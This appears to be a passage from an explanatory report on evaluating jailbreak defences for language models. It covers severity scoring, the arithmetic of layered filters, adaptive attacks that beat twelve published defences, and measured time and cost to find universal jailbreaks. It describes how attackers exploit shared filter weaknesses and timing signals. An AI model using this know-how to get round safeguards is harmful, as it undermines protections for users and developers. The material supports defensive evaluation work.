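| Capability scope | It works for one specific action or target | It works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run a largely automated attack |
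| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain has the most weight and limits how much the other scores can change the rating.

This can reverse the order that a simple success rate would suggest. For example, a widely known jailbreak might work every time but produce only a crude attack that criminals can already buy. Another might take an expert a week to set up, then give that expert everything the unguarded model can do. Under the framework, developers would address the second one first. The first scores zero for capability gain, but developers should still handle it through ordinary security procedures.

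The baseline also changes, because the framework compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic, which had published a similar draft in July 2026, illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Before then, a jailbreak that made a model find the flaw would have been severe. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. Developers therefore have to re-rate old jailbreaks as models and tools change.

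The two drafts share their main ideas, though Anthropic's also lets assessors raise a rating when a fix is unlikely soon. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an earlier scheme from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, counts how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects. None of the Forum's four scores measures that directly, which is odd for a standard meant to work across companies.

It is too early to rank fixes by the Forum's framework. The framework is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it in the meantime. Capability gain will probably be the hardest score to agree on, because it requires knowing what attackers can already do. If developers score jailbreaks of their own models, the disputes that Gleave describes may become disputes about that score.

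## Combining the defences and testing them against adaptive attackers

No defence described so far stops every new attack, so most services use several at once. A language model usually has a filter on incoming requests, training that teaches it to refuse, and a filter on its replies. Security engineers call this "defence in depth" or the "Swiss cheese model". *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* explains that the layers have different weaknesses, so one layer should catch an attack that another misses.

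### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. If every layer misses the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third layers add nothing. In general,

$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(M_1)\;P(M_2 \mid M_1)\;P(M_3 \mid M_1, M_2)$$

where $M_i$ means that layer $i$ misses the attack and the vertical bar means "given". If the second layer misses 60% of the attacks that got past the first, and the third misses 75% of those that got past both, then 4.5% get through. Each layer could still miss exactly 10% of attacks when tested alone, so separate tests can't distinguish 4.5% from 0.1%. The developer has to test the second layer on attacks that have already beaten the first.

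Even a small overlap in what the layers miss can let many more attacks through. Suppose each of the three layers misses 10% of attacks. If 1% of attacks have a feature that defeats every layer, and the layers miss the rest independently, about 1.1% of attacks get through, more than ten times the 0.1% expected if all misses were independent. Adding layers with the same weakness could never bring this below 1%.

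### Why layers miss the same attacks

Two filters trained on the same collection of jailbreaks both lack examples of any family missing from it. Filters fine-tuned from the same base model may also share its weaknesses, such as poor performance in a particular language. Layers that examine different things are more likely to make different mistakes, as Anthropic found when it combined a probe with a separate classifier.

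An attacker can also cause the layers' failures to overlap. Layers may fail independently on old attacks, but someone searching for an input that defeats all of them is looking for cases where they fail together. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a layered system that stopped every standard attack on a set of clearly dangerous requests. The system failed on most of those requests when the attack was designed to get past its layers.

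They had tried to reduce the overlap by hiding the user's prompt from the output filter, so that a prompt that fooled the input filter could not fool both directly. Anthropic's exchange classifier, by contrast, receives both the prompt and the reply. The extra context helps a filter assess the reply but also gives the attacker another way to influence the filter. A service could use one filter of each kind, but this would need more computation and raise more false alarms.

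### False alarms across layers

If any layer can block a request, the false alarms add up. Three layers that each independently flag 1% of harmless requests will together block almost 3%. At the chat service in the last section, three layers with a false positive rate of 0.05% each would flag about 15,000 harmless exchanges a day, compared with 5,000 for one layer.

To keep total false alarms down, each layer needs a stricter threshold, which makes it miss more attacks. The detector in the bell-curve example from the first section has a threshold of 2. Three such detectors with independent false alarms would each need a threshold of about 2.43 to flag, together, the same share of harmless inputs.

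| Arrangement | Harmless inputs flagged | Known attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 2.3% | 50% |
| Three detectors, independent misses | 2.3% | 71% |
| Three detectors, identical misses | 2.3% | 34% |

The last row is an extreme case, but it shows that adding layers can reduce protection when the overall false positive rate is held fixed. A fair comparison between one layer and several therefore has to use the same rate for both. McKenzie and colleagues set each system's thresholds so that it refused 15% of a set of harmless requests. They call this rate impractically high for most uses, so the conditions favoured the defender.

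### Recommendations for layered systems

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers hide which layer blocked a request. Refusals should look alike whether they come from a filter or from the model. For example, the model could write both. The system should also run every layer on every request, even after an early layer has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer blocked it.

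They also advise developers to keep tight control of their filters. If a developer releases a filter or a closely related one, or offers it as a public moderation service, attackers can practise on it. Training the filter on private data, or building it from an unreleased model, makes practice on other models less useful.

The advice about timing conflicts with the main way of making filters cheap to run. Anthropic's cascade saves money by sending only about 10% of traffic to its larger classifier, and running both classifiers on everything would cost about three times as much. Delaying refusals so that they all take about the same time might be cheaper. Uniform refusals also leave honest users with less information for an appeal, because they can't tell whether a filter blocked them by mistake.

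### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates protection

Developers often test a defence on a published list of attacks. These attacks worked on an earlier model, and the developer may have trained the new defence on them or on similar ones. A filter that stored the list and blocked only exact matches would reduce the attack success rate on that list to 0% without stopping any other attack.

The average success rate across a list of attacks is also a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. If 1% of attacks get through, somebody who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure will probably need fewer attempts.

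Defences for image classifiers have repeatedly failed against adaptive attackers. A year after Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, and reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that they had circumvented seven. A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes gradient searches fail without removing the adversarial inputs. For example, if a system rounds every pixel to one of a few values, a tiny change usually has no effect on the loss. The gradient is then zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and robust accuracy looks high.

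In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen newer defences, although some of the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. The strength of an attack is also hard to judge from published results. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that researchers compared new attacks with old ones under different settings and with different numbers of calls to the model, which could unfairly favour one attack.

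### Twelve defences for language models

Testing defences is harder for language models than for image models. With images, automated searches such as PGD need little compute and find adversarial inputs far better than people do. With language models, automated attacks are slow and need a lot of compute, and skilled people often beat them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers responded by relying on fixed lists of attacks or on generic attacks with small budgets, and that defences were therefore evaluated less well than image defences had been a decade earlier.

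"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most of the defences had reported success rates near zero.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
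| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Checks that rely on hidden information | 2 | Every case for one, up to 95% for the other |

Two defences in the first row had allowed as few as 1% of attacks in a standard fixed test. One in the second row had allowed 2%, but an adaptive attack beat it 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues attribute the trained defences' failure to the use of a fixed set of attacks in training, instead of a search for new ones throughout, as in PGD training for images.

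One of the defences with hidden checks was very weak even when the attacker knew nothing about it. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time in that case, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either. Three of the four filters were classifiers fine-tuned from the same small family of language models on similar data, so they were likely to miss the same attacks. Many of the successful inputs also looked ordinary, so a stricter threshold would have blocked more legitimate text.

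These figures are strong evidence that a near-zero success rate against a fixed list of attacks was almost useless for predicting how these defences would do against somebody trying to beat them. The figures don't estimate how often attacks beat the complete systems around leading commercial models, because most of the 12 defences were research methods or freely available filters, and Nasr and colleagues mainly tested each one alone. They also used different tests for different defences, so the table isn't a ranking.

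### The time and money needed to break a model

Nasr and colleagues used a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, and did not measure how much effort each failure took. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break within a day is not truly secure. This is the normal standard in cryptography, but a developer also has reason to care whether an attack takes ten minutes or a day. Some people can't carry out a longer attack, and monitors have more time to notice it.

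The best public figures on this come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). They measure how long expert red-teamers took to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable attack that works across a range of harmful requests.

| Comparison | Less robust | More robust |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two providers' recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
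| Same model: other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row shows a roughly 40-fold increase in effort for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, but it compares only two systems. The attack on the earlier system used a weakness that was already public, so the ten minutes mostly measure how long it took to find and apply a known attack. The later system required a new attack. Under attack, the earlier system complied with 98% of requests and the later one with 89%. Compliance doesn't show that the answers were accurate or that a novice could have used them.

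The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. It also found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack ($R^2 = 0.097$), and attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, gives the same explanation in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. This is encouraging because a company can choose to put more effort into defence, but greater capability alone is no reason to expect the next model to be safer.

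More recent tests don't show a steady rise in the time needed. In spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That figure isn't comparable with those in the first row of the table, because it concerns a different kind of misuse. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

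FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, measures the attacker's costs in money instead. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each of four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with this method would cost more than $14,200.

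Random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok, and expert-guided attacks produced another 385 from half as many attempts. FAR.AI acknowledges in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that its main figures assume a low-effort attacker using its own tools, and that it held some attacks back.

The $14,200 is therefore not the price of breaking the two strongest models by whatever method works. The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI says it fixed those specific attacks before release, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a result of "none found" depends on who tests the model and when.

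### What real attackers do

Much of the research assumes an attacker who uses the model's gradients to find the most damaging change. Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) found simple image tricks in the phishing study described in the first section. They worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes this as a gap between researchers and practitioners.

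Little had changed for network intrusion detection systems by May 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues to say there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to evade such a system. Attackers rarely have access to the model's internals, and operators don't build these systems for outsiders to query. Simple changes that require no knowledge of the model are much more practical for attackers.

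However, defenders might not notice the more sophisticated attacks. An input that gets past a detector raises no alert, and an analyst who later finds it may not be able to tell how the attacker made it. An attacker can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, which is less efficient than using gradients but follows much the same strategy.

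The attackers who misused Claude Code and whoever wrote the script that ESET described also used simple methods, but both were trying to exploit a particular safeguard. Real attackers can therefore be adaptive without being technically sophisticated, and a test that includes only gradient searches would miss their attacks.

Testing only against the simple methods that criminals use today would also be a mistake, because once somebody publishes a difficult attack, others can copy it with little effort. The system that the UK institute broke in ten minutes had a weakness of this kind.

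### What a sound test includes

A developer can't test against every future attack, but can design a test that is much harder to pass by accident. For a new filter on a chat service, it might go as follows:

1. Keep whole families of attack out of the filter's training and tuning data, as ImageNet-UA does for images, and report the result for each family. The average can hide one family that almost always succeeds.
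2. Give the testers the filter's design, and have them attack the complete system as well as each layer. Use people as well as automated tools. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants in their red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time.
3. State the budget, including the number of queries, hours of expert time and amount of computation, and what the testers knew. Report how success rises as the budget grows.
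4. Measure the false positive rate of the whole system on ordinary traffic, with the thresholds that the service will actually use. Include harmless requests on sensitive subjects.
5. Repeat the test after every update to the model, the filter or the thresholds, and run it on the version that users will receive.

The fourth step prevents a developer from reporting strong protection at one threshold and few false alarms at another. The fifth is meant to close the gap that remained in the tests of GPT-5.5.

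The developer also has to define success before the test starts. Anthropic's bounty programme and FAR.AI, for example, used different standards, so the same attack could count as a success under one and a failure under the other. If another language model judges the answers, people should check a sample, because attacks can fool the judge too. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

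A test in which no attack succeeds needs careful interpretation. If a filter lets through 1% of attacks, 300 independent attempts will all fail about 5% of the time, so 300 failed attempts don't rule out a 1% success rate. This calculation applies only to attacks like those in the test. A better report would also describe the attackers' effort, for example by saying that five experts who knew the design spent 40 hours each and found no universal jailbreak. Readers could then compare that effort with what they expect from a real attacker.

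Rerunning each successful attack on the next version of the defence is a good way to check that an old weakness hasn't come back. But after a few updates, these saved attacks become another fixed list that the defence has learned to pass. The developer therefore needs new attacks for each round, preferably from people who didn't help build the defence, and should permanently keep some of them out of the training data.
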